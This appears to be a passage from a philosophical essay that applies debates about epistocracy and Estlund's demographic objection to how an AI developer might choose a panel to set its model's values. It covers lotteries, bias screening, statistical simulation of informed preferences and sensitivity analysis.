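But a changing membership is not enough. Landa and Pevnick imagine a country that gives everyone an IQ test every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. Voters would gain and lose power as their scores changed, yet the usual objections would still apply. They would also apply to rotating panels drawn from people who passed the developer's examination, because the nine-tenths of the public who hadn't passed would never serve.

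If the draw includes the whole public, nobody is formally excluded, but hardly anybody will serve. East Belgium has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. Its council takes sixteen new members a year, or 960 in sixty years, which is about one for every eighty inhabitants. If a model has millions of users, each of them would have almost no chance of sitting on a panel of twelve. The religious user could then say that strangers will always decide for her, even if the strangers change each year.

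She also has no say in when they leave. Landa and Pevnick (2020) object that government by lottery asks citizens to defer to the people drawn. Citizens can criticise or protest, but nobody asks for their verdict. A rotating panel leaves on the same date whether it judged well or badly. Its members have the advantage of not needing to campaign or please donors, but a member who does harm faces no penalty.

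### When successive panels disagree

Rotation can also produce evidence about whether a panel's membership affects its conclusions. In 2022 a citizens' panel in East Belgium proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The groups may have disagreed because their members differed, or because people had learned more about smartphones by then. Asking both groups at the same time would have made it easier to tell which.

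A developer could put the same question to several panels. Suppose that on one question every member with the trait prefers one answer and everyone else prefers the other. If 60% of the pool has the trait, about 67% of panels would choose the first answer, 16% would choose the second and the rest would tie. The chance that ten panels would all choose the first answer is under 2%, so the developer would almost certainly see them disagree. The developer could then look for what the dissenting panels had in common, even if nobody had suspected the trait.

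If 95% of the pool had the trait, however, practically every panel would give the same answer, and the developer might take ten matching verdicts as proof that the answer was right. Comparing panels can expose a trait only if it varies between them. Everyone who passes the examination, for instance, was willing to spend months studying for it, so comparing panels of graduates can't show how that willingness affects their judgement.

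### Experience and permanent staff

Rotation also loses experience. Landa and Pevnick distinguish the knowledge of a specialist, such as an epidemiologist, from expertise in making policy, which includes judging specialists' advice and knowing what is feasible. Legislators gain this expertise by working on the same subject for years. Edward Kennedy did so on healthcare and John McCain on defence spending, and party colleagues who shared their broad values often deferred to their judgement.

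East Belgium reduces the loss by staggering the terms of its 24 council members. At any time, sixteen have served at least six months and none has served more than eighteen. A panel that writes an AI model's values could also stagger its terms, and its members would have time to see how an earlier rule had worked.

The right length for a term is disputed. In the comments under Yoram's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition*, one reader criticises the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal that citizens chosen by lot should serve for three years on $100,000 a year. He worries that they would "go native", because they would be richer than most people and spend their days among experts and lobbyists. Yoram answers that members who serve only briefly can't turn their own ideas into policy and are effectively controlled by the professionals around them. He doubts that people lose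 their values within a few years.

If members do pick up attitudes in office, rotation limits the damage. Suppose that every six months, a tenth of the members who lack the impatience with religion acquire it. If a panel were drawn from the public and its members never changed, most of them would have the trait after two and a half years, and 72% after five. With terms like East Belgium's, the share would stay at about 28%.

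Shorter terms, however, leave more power with the people who don't rotate. In East Belgium, a parliamentary employee called the Permanent Secretary draws the council's members by lot, manages the budget, gives the panels their information, invites the experts and picks the moderator. *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement* (2019), the plan for the system, already had a permanent secretariat run the lottery, prepare the information and invite experts. Members might resist a secretary who steered them, but few will have watched her work long enough to notice.

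An AI developer's permanent staff would have at least as much influence. If they were impatient with religion, they could pass that attitude on to ten panels in turn, all drawn fairly from the public. The panels would then agree with one another, so the developer would have no reason to suspect its staff.

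## Screening for bias and correcting for it statistically

The developer could also test candidates for the damaging trait and turn away those who have it. Similarly, as Brennan points out in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the United States draws potential jurors at random but sometimes disqualifies people who show bias. If the developer had a perfect test for impatience with religion, every panel member would be a trained person without the trait, and each would pick the better rule with probability 0.70, compared with 0.64 under the trained lottery. Alternatively, the developer could survey the whole public and estimate statistically what people would want if they all had the training.

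### Testing candidates for bias as well as knowledge

Critics such as Hannon point out that knowledgeable citizens are often the most partisan. Gibbons (2022) replies in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* that even if well-informed people are on average worse at changing their minds when the evidence changes, some are still fair-minded, and an epistocrat could look for them. Gibbons calls the methods for finding them "refined selection mechanisms".

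Screening and statistical correction could work only if knowledge can be separated from bias. Research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gives some reason to think it can. They found that knowledgeable people defend their existing opinions more stubbornly than others do. They explain that people who know and care little about politics lack the drive and ability to defend their attitudes, not that they are especially even-handed. If commitment drives people both to learn and to argue unfairly, someone who learned for another reason may be free of the bias.

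Gibbons also doubts that we can learn much about real experts from these studies. Taber and Lodge gave people seventeen questions on general political knowledge and counted the better-scoring half as sophisticated. Another study used only three questions. Doing well on such a quiz would not qualify somebody for a council of economists and political scientists, or for the developer's panel. Gibbons concedes, though, that nobody has shown real experts to be fairer than other people.

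Gibbons considers two kinds of test. An indirect test measures general reasoning, for example with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. It is cheap, but it helps only if people who solve the puzzles also reason fairly about politics, and he notes that the legal scholar Dan Kahan has suggested the opposite. A direct test examines how candidates handle political arguments, such as whether they can accept evidence against their own side or state the best case for a view they reject. Gibbons thinks direct tests are much more accurate but too slow and expensive for a whole electorate. He would use them for small bodies, such as a council of experts with a veto over legislation. The developer has only a hundred qualified people to examine, so it could afford direct tests.

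The worked panel shows how good the test has to be. Before any screening, the pool contains 60 people with the trait and 40 without it:

| Turned away, with the trait | Turned away, without it | Share with the trait among the rest | Average chance of picking the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 0.520 |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 0.564 |
| 80% | 10% | 25% | 0.625 |
| 10% | 30% | 66% | 0.502 |

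Even a rough test can lift the pool above the public's 0.55. A test that never turned away anyone without the trait would need to catch only a third of the people who have it for the pool to match the public. The bottom row shows what might happen with an indirect test if Kahan is right and people with the trait are better at puzzles. But the developer can't work out which row describes its test unless it has some other way of finding out who has the trait.

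Estlund doubted that officials could count hidden racists, but a hidden trait is a little easier to detect among the candidates for a small panel. The developer could give each candidate a long series of cases made up of pairs, in which a devout user and a secular user have the same problem, and compare the answers. The two cases in each pair would be separated so that the match is hard to spot. Candidates wouldn't have to confess to anything. But some would guess the purpose, and the examiners would have to decide when a different answer shows impatience and when it is a sensible response to a different person. Examiners who shared the impatience might not notice it in the candidates.

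A test like this works only on a trait that somebody has identified. Gibbons's direct tests are broader, because a person who weighs unwelcome evidence fairly should be less vulnerable to many biases, including some that nobody has thought of. But on Ingham and Wiens's account, selection bias can occur without any fault in anyone's reasoning, and Gibbons's tests miss those cases. For example, a candidate may follow every argument carefully but have spent her whole life among people who don't pray. The screen is also another exam, so the doubter can ask what else the people who pass it have in common.

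### Extending expert power where it has a good record

Gibbons's other proposal relies on the records of institutions, without trying to find out what the experts in them are like. He would extend or protect experts' power only where institutions of the same kind have already done better than more democratic ones, and he calls these institutions "conservative". Most of his examples come from the economist Garett Jones, who argues that independent central banks are associated with lower inflation and fewer financial crises, and that appointed city treasurers manage money better than elected ones. Jones also suggests a Federal Tax Board to settle the details of taxation after Congress has decided the broad policy. Gibbons doesn't vouch for Jones's reading of the data, but he argues that if the record is good, we can defend the institution even if its experts are less rational than the public.

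This is a strong reply to the demographic objection, because a record measures the net result of the experts' good and bad traits. Anyone who could count the right answers would find that the qualified pool scores 0.52 and the town 0.55, without knowing about training or impatience. If experts had instead done better over many decisions, they would have done so despite any damaging traits, including any that are only conjectured. Gibbons adds that a record also covers how experts behave as a group. Fair-minded individuals can make up a badly run committee, so testing each member can't guarantee a good group.

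But a record requires that people can observe the results and agree on which are good. Almost everyone can read an inflation figure, and most people want to avoid a banking crisis. Jones draws on work by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole to recommend unelected officials where technical details matter and the debate is more about facts than values. Much of what the developer's panel decides doesn't fit that description.

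The comparison can also go wrong in the same way as the comparison of patients on statins. Countries that made their central banks independent may already have had calmer politics or sounder public finances, which might explain part of the difference in inflation. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, but a critic may suspect others. A record of one institution's results therefore needs a fair comparison with what would have happened without it, and most records don't include one.

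A new panel has no record. Gibbons allows for this, since he expects the class of conservative institutions to grow as evidence comes in. The developer could start by giving the panel authority only over technical questions, such as which instructions would help a user make a poison, and check its answers against those of outside chemists. If the panel did well, the developer would have grounds for leaving chemistry questions to it. But the religious user would learn very little from that record about how the same people would treat her.

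### Estimating what an informed public would want

The statistical approach gives nobody extra votes. Brennan, who calls it "government by simulated oracle", explained it in the Los Angeles Times (2016). Citizens say which candidates and policies they support, take a test of basic political knowledge and give their demographic details. Statisticians then estimate the public's "enlightened preferences", meaning what a population with the same demographic make-up would support if it were better informed. The government could then act on those preferences instead of people's actual ones. Brennan claims that this version of epistocracy avoids giving some demographic groups more power than others.

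Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, sets out the procedure, which he takes from the political scientist Scott Althaus:

1. Ask a large number of people about their political preferences, record their age, income, religion and so on, and test their knowledge with questions such as who holds a particular office.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the chance that a person supports a policy from her test score and her personal details.
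3. For each person, raise the score to the maximum, leave everything else as it is, and read off the new prediction.
4. Average the predictions to estimate how much support the policy would have if everybody were fully informed.

The procedure compares better- and worse-informed people who are otherwise alike, rather than handing the decision to the people with the best scores. A poor woman with a low score therefore isn't simply assigned the opinions of a rich man with a high one. If the survey covers the whole public, the procedure also keeps each group's share of the population. On Ahlstrom-Vij's account, the procedure isn't an epistocracy, because everyone still takes part.

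Althaus applied the method to American surveys and found that the informed public differed from the actual one by 6.5 percentage points on the average question. This difference changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about how the country should be governed. The effect on who wins elections seems to be smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that when Larry Bartels simulated six American presidential elections, informed voters chose the same winner every time. The result is more likely to change where there are more parties, as it did in two of six Swedish elections.

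Ahlstrom-Vij's own example is Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He used a survey of 2,194 people, 1,467 of whom gave complete answers, and built the knowledge score from four of its questions. Support for remaining rose from 49.4% to 54.5% when he gave everyone the top score.

It is less clear that such a score measures the right knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that the choice of questions matters little, since people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. But Gilens's *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) found that learning particular facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, significantly changes Americans' views, and that tests of general knowledge don't adequately capture this effect. A simulation that gives everyone a perfect score could therefore still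 omit facts that would change their views.

Gilens got part of his evidence from randomised experiments, which avoid selection bias for the same reason the trained lottery does. The simulation lacks this protection because it relies on people who informed themselves.

### What the survey doesn't record

Estlund had already made this criticism in a 2006 exchange on the website Cato Unbound. The economist Bryan Caplan had studied how education affects people's opinions and controlled for race, class, gender and religion, which means comparing people who are alike in those respects. Estlund agreed that this was wise, but replied that researchers know to control for those factors only because of past experience, and that "it's often hasty to suppose that history is over." Some other factor that goes along with education might still outweigh its benefits.

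The worked panel shows how such a factor distorts the estimate. Suppose the developer surveys the whole town but records nothing that correlates with impatience with religion. On the average question, 52% of trained people and about 55% of untrained people favour the better rule. The model therefore estimates that training lowers a person's chance of favouring the better rule by about 0.03, when training raises it by 0.10. The simulation then gives everyone the training and returns 0.52, but the figure would be 0.64 if the developer actually trained the whole town.

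A developer who followed the majority might still get the better rule, since 52% is more than half. But suppose again that the trait does all its damage on three questions in every five. On those questions only 40% of the trained people favour the better rule, so the oracle would choose the worse one. The untrained town would have chosen the better rule with 51% in favour, and a town that had really received the training would have chosen it with 60%.

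The error equals the loss from the trait multiplied by the gap in trait share that remains among people who look alike in the survey. With the full gap of 40 points, the error is 0.12. Better survey questions would reduce it by narrowing the gap. If the developer recorded people's religion and this halved the gap, the simulation would return 0.58. The added questions would have to remove more than a quarter of the gap for the simulation to do better than the public does now.

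Ahlstrom-Vij answers Estlund with a dilemma. If a critic names a factor that the model leaves out, statisticians can build a better model. If she says only that there might be one, she is demanding certainty. No electoral system meets that standard, because low turnout or voter suppression may always distort a result undetected. This reply works against a critic who says only that something might be missing, but Ingham and Wiens have a more specific worry. Suppose two people are alike in everything the survey records, but only one of them gets full marks. It may be that the better-informed one is more ambitious or more partisan, and either trait would probably affect her politics in other ways too. Ingham and Wiens don't need certainty that a factor is missing, because the difference in scores must have some cause and the plausible causes are worrying.

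The referendum example also shows why it is hard to build a better model. When Ahlstrom-Vij reran the referendum model with a measure of authoritarian attitudes, based on questions about the death penalty, criminal sentences and respect for traditional values, the effect of information fell from 5.1 points to 2.5. He usually leaves this measure out because he thinks learning about politics early in life affects whether people develop an authoritarian disposition. If he is right, controlling for these attitudes hides part of the effect of information. If authoritarian people are instead less likely to become informed, leaving the attitudes out exaggerates that effect. Researchers can't tell which happened from a survey taken at one time, and both may be partly true.

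He suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models, and all three of his pointed towards remaining. That gives some reassurance about factors on which the models differ, but none about a factor the survey didn't cover, because every model leaves it out.

Gibbons proposes a modified oracle that would simulate high rationality as well as high knowledge. This would help with partisanship, but everyone surveyed would have to be tested for rationality, and he thinks the accurate tests are too expensive to use on large numbers of people. A sample of a few thousand might be affordable, but the result would then depend on the few people who scored high and were fair-minded, and on why they had turned out that way.

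Ahlstrom-Vij also argues that the simulation respects people's wishes, because what someone really prefers is what she would prefer if she were informed. He imagines a voter who supports cutting immigration to help the economy, then regrets his choice when he learns that immigration tends to be good for the economy. The example is persuasive as long as the voter himself learns the truth, but the religious user never takes the course. The developer predicts her informed opinion from other people's, and unless it estimates the effect of training separately for believers, most of the shift it applies to her opinion will come from people who find her religion tiresome. She would have good reason to deny that the result was her real preference.

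### How strong an unknown trait would have to be

When statisticians can't measure a factor, they can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to explain a result. The best-known early use of this method was in the dispute over smoking. By the 1950s, researchers had found that cigarette smokers had about nine times the non-smokers' risk of lung cancer. Sceptics such as the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied that if smoking had no effect on cancer risk, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

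Suppose that only people with the trait ever get lung cancer. Smokers will then have nine times the risk only if the trait is nine times as common among them. If people without the trait sometimes get cancer too, they add cases to both groups and bring the two rates closer together. The trait would then have to be even more unevenly spread, and nobody knew of a trait like that.

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett extended this approach in *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020) to regression, the type of model most social scientists use. In the simplest case, the error from leaving out a factor equals its effect on the outcome multiplied by how unevenly it is spread between the groups. Cinelli and Hazlett re-express both quantities as shares of the variation that the model leaves unexplained, so that researchers can compare an unknown factor with one they have measured. In their example, people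 in Darfur who had suffered violence in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace. A hidden factor could reduce the estimated effect of violence to zero only if it were more than three times as strongly related to violence and attitudes as gender was.

The rule for when a qualified group does worse than the public contains the same product, the gap in trait share times the loss from the trait. In the worked panel it must exceed 0.09, the most that training contributes to the difference between the pool and the public. The less damaging a trait is, the more unevenly it must be spread:

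| Loss from the trait | Gap in trait share that would cancel the training |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 points |
| 0.15 | 60 points |
| 0.30 | 30 points |
| 0.60 | 15 points |

The qualified pool is a tenth of the town, so the gap can be at most 90 points, which would require every qualified person to have the trait and nobody else to have it. A single trait that lowers a person's chance of being right by 0.10 or less therefore cannot put the pool behind the public. An untrained person starts with a 0.60 chance, and no trait can lower it by more than that, so even the most damaging trait would have to be at least 15 points more common in the pool to put it behind.

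The developer can also compare a hidden trait with an observed one, as Cinelli and Hazlett do. Men are 90% of the pool and half of the public, a gap of 40 points. A hidden trait as unevenly spread as gender would have to reduce performance by more than 0.225 for the pool to do worse than the public. The doubter doesn't have to name the trait, but she does have to think it plausible that one so common and so harmful has escaped notice.

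She could answer that there may be many traits. Ten traits that each subtract 0.04 from the people who have them, and are each 25 points more common in the pool, would together subtract 0.10 from the pool's average, which is more than training adds, and nobody would be likely to notice any one of them. But traits can also be rarer in the pool. If each of the ten were equally likely to be 25 points more common or 25 points rarer, independently of the others, all ten would have to be more common to cancel the benefit of training. The chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

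The doubter therefore needs a reason to expect the traits to have effects in the same direction, and she may have one. A strong wish to make decisions for other people could lead someone to study for the examination and also make them overconfident, partisan and impatient. The ten small traits would then have the combined effect of a single large one.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has measured the 0.09. Cornfield could start from a ninefold difference in deaths, which can be counted. The developer got 0.09 by assuming that training adds 0.10. If training really adds 0.03, the bound falls to 0.027, and a trait that subtracts 0.10 would need a gap of only 27 points. Someone who accepts Estlund's political value of education has agreed that education helps, other things equal, but not that it helps by any particular amount. To measure the amount, researchers would need to know which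 decisions were correct.

On some questions they do know. The developer could take a few hundred volunteers, train half of them at random, and ask all of them which instructions would produce a working poison. The difference between the two halves' scores would estimate what training adds on questions of that kind. The developer couldn't do the same for how the model should answer a woman praying to recover, because the religious user and the developer might mark the same answers differently and so get different figures for the value of the training.

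## Whether the objection can be answered at all

Suppose the developer balances its panel, trains people drawn by lot, screens them for impatience with religion and builds up a good record on technical questions. The religious user can still say that the members may share some damaging trait that nobody has thought of, and she can repeat this whatever the developer measures next. Estlund's doubter could make the same reply once the government had balanced its educated voters for every trait it could count.

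Estlund thinks such a doubt may be enough to defeat a claim to rule. His critics reply that nobody could answer it, and that it defeats equal voting as thoroughly as Mill's extra votes.

### Why checking traits one by one never ends

The user suspects that at least one damaging trait is more common among the experts than among the public. A single example would prove her right, but to prove her wrong by checking traits, the developer would have to check every one. Sensitivity analysis shows only how common and harmful a hidden trait would have to be to cancel the benefit of training, and even that requires knowing how large the benefit is.

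A good record can still answer this kind of doubt about experts, as it does for engineers whose bridges stand up. The doubt is unanswerable only where people also disagree about which results are good, as they do about much of politics and about how an AI model should speak to a woman who is praying to recover.

Estlund can say that this is how it should be, because the burden of proof lies with the people who want extra power. Similarly, in a criminal court the defence doesn't have to name another culprit, and a defendant goes free if the prosecution can't prove its case, even if he did it.

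But courts do convict people. Jurors usually doubt a case for ordinary reasons, such as a witness who changed her story, and further evidence can remove those doubts. If a juror could acquit merely because some unknown person might have committed the crime, no evidence would ever be enough. Trials would then be pointless, which is a good reason to think such a doubt isn't reasonable.

### Mulligan's viability constraint

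In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan proposes a rule based on a similar thought. Public reason is the idea that political power is legitimate only if nobody can reasonably reject the grounds for it, and Estlund's general acceptability condition is one version. Mulligan's rule, which he calls the viability constraint, is that an objection based on public reason is sound only if it doesn't show every plausible political arrangement to be unjustifiable. An anarchist might welcome an objection that defeats every government, but Estlund can't, because he assumes that some government can be legitimate.

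Estlund has some room to resist Mulligan's constraint. He says he won't define qualified objections to guarantee that some justification survives them. If he drew the line wherever democracy needed it to pass, his condition wouldn't test democracy at all, and Mulligan's constraint might look like a way of doing that. But Estlund also says an argument has probably gone wrong if it leaves no room for convictions we think we ought to keep, and the conviction that some government is legitimate is surely one of them.

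Mulligan then narrows the constraint. He says that, since most political philosophers already accept democracy, an objection to epistocracy fails if it defeats democracy too. That doesn't follow, because there may be other plausible arrangements. Mulligan himself counts Guerrero's proposal to choose legislators by lottery as a reasonable rival to democracy. An objection that defeated Mill's scheme and equal voting, but not a lottery, would satisfy the constraint as he first states it. It would still be a problem for most opponents of epistocracy, who want to keep elections.

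### A demographic objection to democracy

Mulligan copies the objection's structure to show that it does defeat democracy. Estlund grants that education improves political judgement but doubts that the educated judge better than others. Mulligan similarly grants that large groups are good at finding right answers but doubts that real electorates are. He illustrates the advantage of numbers with Condorcet's theorem. If more than 2,633 people are each right 52% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right more often than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But the voters may share biases that cancel this advantage.

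His evidence comes mainly from the economist Bryan Caplan, who compared the American public's beliefs about the economy with those of economists. Caplan found that the public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too gloomy about the economy. These errors don't favour either party. The public is more likely than economists to blame slow growth on taxes and welfare, but less likely to think trade agreements help. Mulligan also cites several studies that found racism lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in the 2008 presidential election, and he thinks a well-chosen group of experts would be less racist.

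By Estlund's standard, Mulligan only has to show that a reasonable person could think these biases outweigh the advantage of numbers. Mulligan points out that he has offered far more evidence than Estlund did against the educated.

How much this weakens Estlund's position depends on what he claims for democracy. His theory, epistemic proceduralism, requires that democracy do better than chance and that it be the best method, or nearly so, among those that no qualified objection defeats. Democracy can meet both conditions even if some experts would judge better than voters, as economists might on trade policy.

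But she might also doubt that voters do better than chance. In the town of 1,000, the average person picks the better rule with probability 0.55. If 37% of the townspeople had the impatience with religion instead of 20%, the average would fall to just under one half, and a vote of the whole town would do slightly worse than a coin toss. Estlund points out that Democrats and Republicans in Congress oppose each other on many issues, so they can't both be right about those issues more often than not, and he thinks either party could easily be worse than random. This is one reason he rests his case for democracy on something other than Condorcet's theorem. But Mulligan's doubter can ask whether some shared bias also cancels whatever other support he offers.

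### Equal voting as the default

Estlund expected this challenge. He accepts that democracy must also meet the general acceptability condition, because people who lose a vote must still obey the law. He rejects Rousseau's idea that each citizen of a true democracy obeys only himself. But he thinks unequal voting adds another kind of rule. Under equal voting, someone who is outvoted today has as much say as anyone else in the next decision, while someone with a single vote under Mill's scheme is formally and permanently below those with two. The epistocrat has to justify this additional inequality. If he can't, people vote as equals. Estlund says he isn't assuming that democracy is better, because his condition demands a justification for every relation of power, and unequal voting contains one that equal voting lacks.

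Mulligan gives four answers, which vary greatly in strength. One relies on Estlund's definition of democracy as the actual collective authorisation of laws by the people subject to them. Mill's scheme fits this definition because everybody has a vote, so if universal suffrage is the protected default, Mill's scheme seems protected too. This is a problem of wording, and Estlund fixes it in his chapter on Mill by giving the default status to equal suffrage.

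Mulligan gives a much better answer when he points out that democratic citizens are already subject to the power of police officers, university administrators and government agencies. American federal agencies write rules that bind everybody and carry criminal penalties, and they don't have to follow the public comments they invite. Landa and Pevnick similarly argue that representative democracy isn't the "absence" of a ruling relation, since elections are one particular and controversial way of selecting people to rule. Estlund could reply that every citizen has an equal vote in choosing the politicians who appoint the officials. That is a significant difference from Mill's scheme, but it makes the objection to unequal power depend on how people get that power. An epistocrat could then ask why getting it by passing an open examination is so much worse than getting it by winning an election.

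Mulligan also argues that if nobody has authority until someone has justified it, the default should be anarchy. He sees no reason to think that an epistocracy would control its citizens more than a democracy would, since American voters could choose to repeal the Bill of Rights and adopt a command economy. This doesn't quite answer Estlund, who agrees that democracy needs a justification and gives it a head start only over unequal voting. But it does show that the head start achieves little, because if equal voting also fails the condition, defeating Mill leaves us with no legitimate government.

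The remaining answer is about resentment. Estlund calls claims that some citizens are wiser than others "invidious comparisons", and Mulligan replies that American democracy is already deeply invidious. He resents that prominent right-wing voices treat him as a coward and an idiot for his political views, although he spent four years in the military and six as a CIA officer. But Estlund's case against extra votes doesn't depend on anyone resenting them.

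Quong (2010), in *The distribution of authority*, attacks the default more directly. He argues that epistocracy does not contain more authority than democracy in any way that gives it a heavier burden of justification. A citizen who refuses to pay a tax faces the same penalty whether or not other people had more votes than she did. Quong suggests that Estlund is presuming, without defending it, that distributions of authority are easier to justify when they are equal or favour the worse off. He then proposes a defence of that presumption based on Rawls. If that defence succeeds, Estlund keeps his default, but he has to add a principle about how authority should be shared, although he had hoped to get the default from the acceptability condition alone.

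### What Estlund concedes about equal voting

Even with the default in place, Estlund admits that his argument can't show equal voting to be wiser than the alternatives. Suppose a government excuses rural people from half of all elections so they can farm. A critic can't object that decisions will miss what only rural voters know, because Estlund has already rejected that appeal to special insight. He concludes that comparisons of wisdom can support neither equal votes nor unequal ones.

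Other arguments for equal voting remain. If city voters would look after themselves at the countryside's expense, rural people have a good reason, unrelated to insight, to demand equal votes. Fairness and equal respect are also possible grounds. Estlund is less sure about rejecting claims of special insight than about rejecting Mill, because claims that a group is wiser overall are more closely connected to the history of bigotry and sexism. He leaves open whether he has been too strict.

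A democrat who believes that everyone should vote because everyone knows something useful may therefore have to give up that argument if she uses Estlund's against Mill. If she appeals to fairness instead, she faces Estlund's point that tossing a coin is also fair. Estlund avoids this problem because his theory requires democracy both to do better than a coin and to treat nobody as wiser than anyone else. Mulligan's doubter attacks the claim that democracy does better than a coin.

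### When the experts already decide

Ingham and Wiens need no default, because they claim only that nobody has reason to expect an epistocracy to choose better. But Gibbons argues that uninformed voters may also have damaging traits, and that a diverse electorate may be too polarised to benefit from its diversity. Citizens of an established epistocracy would then have no reason of this kind to expect better choices from democracy, so which system looks like a serious proposal would depend on which one a country already has.

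This has consequences for existing democracies, because all of them leave some decisions to experts, such as independent central banks, courts and civil services, or exclude some people for lack of competence, such as children. Anyone who says that an elected central bank would make better decisions faces the demographic objection. Some reformers want to give young people extra votes or reserved seats in parliament, arguing that they have a greater stake in the distant future. A critic can answer that they may be less mature. Gibbons applies the point to votes for women, which Mill defended in *The Subjection of Women* partly because he expected them to improve society. Mill's arguments from justice are unaffected, but his claim about improvement becomes hard to defend.

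The demographic objection would have the alarming result of supporting keeping women from voting only if reformers had to show that a change would improve the quality of decisions. If nobody could tell whether men alone would choose better or worse than men and women together, the question of quality would be undecided, and justice would still clearly have been on the side of the reformers. The objection's bias towards existing arrangements comes from the burden of proof, which Ingham and Wiens place on the epistocrat because he is proposing a change.

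Gibbons considers the reply that democracy is valuable in itself, so a tie in the quality of decisions is enough to favour it. He answers that good results can outweigh this value, since almost every theory of democracy allows undemocratic decisions when they are needed to prevent sufficiently bad outcomes. He concludes that if we can't rule out that an expert body is preventing such outcomes, we should be cautious about replacing it. But ignorance alone doesn't support caution. If we have no idea which body would judge better, the new one is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, and any value that democracy has in itself should settle the matter. Caution makes more sense for central banks because, on Jones's evidence, the independent ones have done better, and the demographic objection adds nothing to that evidence.

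The other reply Gibbons considers is that democracies have a long record of doing well, while epistocracy is mostly untried. He accepts that democracies tend to be richer and better at protecting liberties, but answers that some expert institutions have good records too. He also argues that we can't predict from a general record what will happen when a particular reform gives certain people power over certain questions, and that we may learn this only by trying it. This is right about new kinds of reform, such as extra votes for the young. It is less convincing when a country copies an institution that has done well elsewhere, because the record then concerns similar people deciding similar questions.

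### An objection that the objector must apply to herself

Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that if education can go along with traits that damage judgement, it can also go along with traits that improve it. For example, educated people might be less racist than others, and he cites research linking higher education with less racial prejudice. If they are, the doubter's own reasoning would strengthen the case for Mill. He adds that surveys could settle some of these questions. If psychologists showed that the educated were much less biased than everyone else, a citizen who knew this could no longer raise a qualified objection by suspecting the opposite.

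Estlund's doubter would then appeal to traits that nobody has named. Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes two versions of this appeal. The doubter might point to the bare logical possibility that such a trait exists, which Lippert-Rasmussen thinks gives no reason to doubt anything. Or she might argue that privileged groups in the past turned out to have biases that nobody had noticed, and that we can't show our situation is different. The second version matters more because Estlund relies on history in this way.

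Lippert-Rasmussen replies with what he calls a coherence requirement. An objection to one arrangement doesn't count if the person raising it must admit that we need either that arrangement or an alternative, and that there is no reason to think the alternative avoids a similar objection. Any voting system gives people equal or unequal votes. Someone who rejects unequal votes because the educated may have a hidden bias must admit that the whole electorate may have one too, since majorities have sometimes been more biased than educated minorities. So she can't consistently raise this objection against unequal voting alone unless she has evidence that a particular bias is more common among the educated, which would be a reason to treat the two cases differently.

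Unlike Mulligan's viability constraint, this requirement applies to the person objecting. An anarchist could meet it, since he doesn't accept that we need a voting system at all. Estlund's supporters could also claim to meet it by saying that equal voting doesn't depend on a claim that anyone is wiser, so a hidden bias in the public doesn't undermine it the way a hidden bias in the educated undermines Mill's argument. I think this reply works for the comparison between the two systems, but Estlund's argument also requires voters to do better than chance, and a hidden bias could prevent that.

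Children are a harder case for Estlund. If only adults vote, they might spend too much on diseases of old age and too little on schools, or set speed limits that suit drivers and endanger children. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that if a suspicion of hidden bias is enough to defeat Mill's proposal, it should also defeat the rule that only adults may vote. Replying that adults are better judges of children's interests doesn't help, because men once claimed to be better judges of women's interests. In a footnote, Estlund says he is inclined to defend excluding children, but admits that their exclusion raises an important challenge to his argument.

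Estlund could say that children grow up, so nobody's subjection is permanent. But the same reply would also apply to other schemes in which power changes hands. Lippert-Rasmussen describes one in which judges' votes count for more in referendums on criminal justice and teachers' votes count for more in those on education. If everyone had extra weight on some subject, no citizen would be permanently below the others, and Estlund would have much less to object to under his own default.

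The acceptability condition also doesn't rule out rule by experts when most people's objections are disqualified. Estlund says that a justification needn't satisfy Nazis. In a country where nearly everyone was a Nazi, the few others could claim to judge better, and the condition wouldn't block that claim. Estlund would probably welcome this result, but he would then be accepting that better judgement can sometimes help to justify unequal power. He would also have to explain why an objection from someone who knows nothing about the issue counts when a Nazi's doesn't.

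Lippert-Rasmussen's own argument against rule by experts works even if everybody agrees who the experts are. People may be more willing to carry out a decision that they helped to make. Suppose the developer's panel writes the best possible rule for conversations about illness, but devout users stop using the model because they had no part in writing it. A mixed group might have written a slightly worse rule that those users accepted, and more of them would have gone to see a doctor. He admits that this argument doesn't defeat epistocracy everywhere, because people will sometimes cooperate with experts. But it depends on how people respond, which a researcher could study.

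### How much evidence a doubter needs

Estlund asks on what grounds anyone could disqualify a doubt about hidden or unnamed traits. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that the doubter can't hold it consistently, and Mulligan answers that it has no evidence behind it. In Mulligan's view, a reasonable objector is thoughtful and has a good grasp of the ideas and of history. She may be wrong, and her evidence needn't be decisive, but she must have some. People who reject laws based on scripture meet this standard because they can point out that the evidence for the doctrine is weak, that other religions have equally good support, and that theocracies have endangered liberty.

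Mulligan complains that without such a standard, Estlund's theory is unverifiable and unfalsifiable, because nobody can confirm a latent trait and no amount of evidence can rule out a conjectural one. The complaint applies to the doubter's suspicion, which is an ordinary claim about what a group of people is like, but it isn't a fair test of the whole theory. Estlund's central claim is a moral one about what the powerful owe to the people they rule, and no experiment could refute the viability constraint either.

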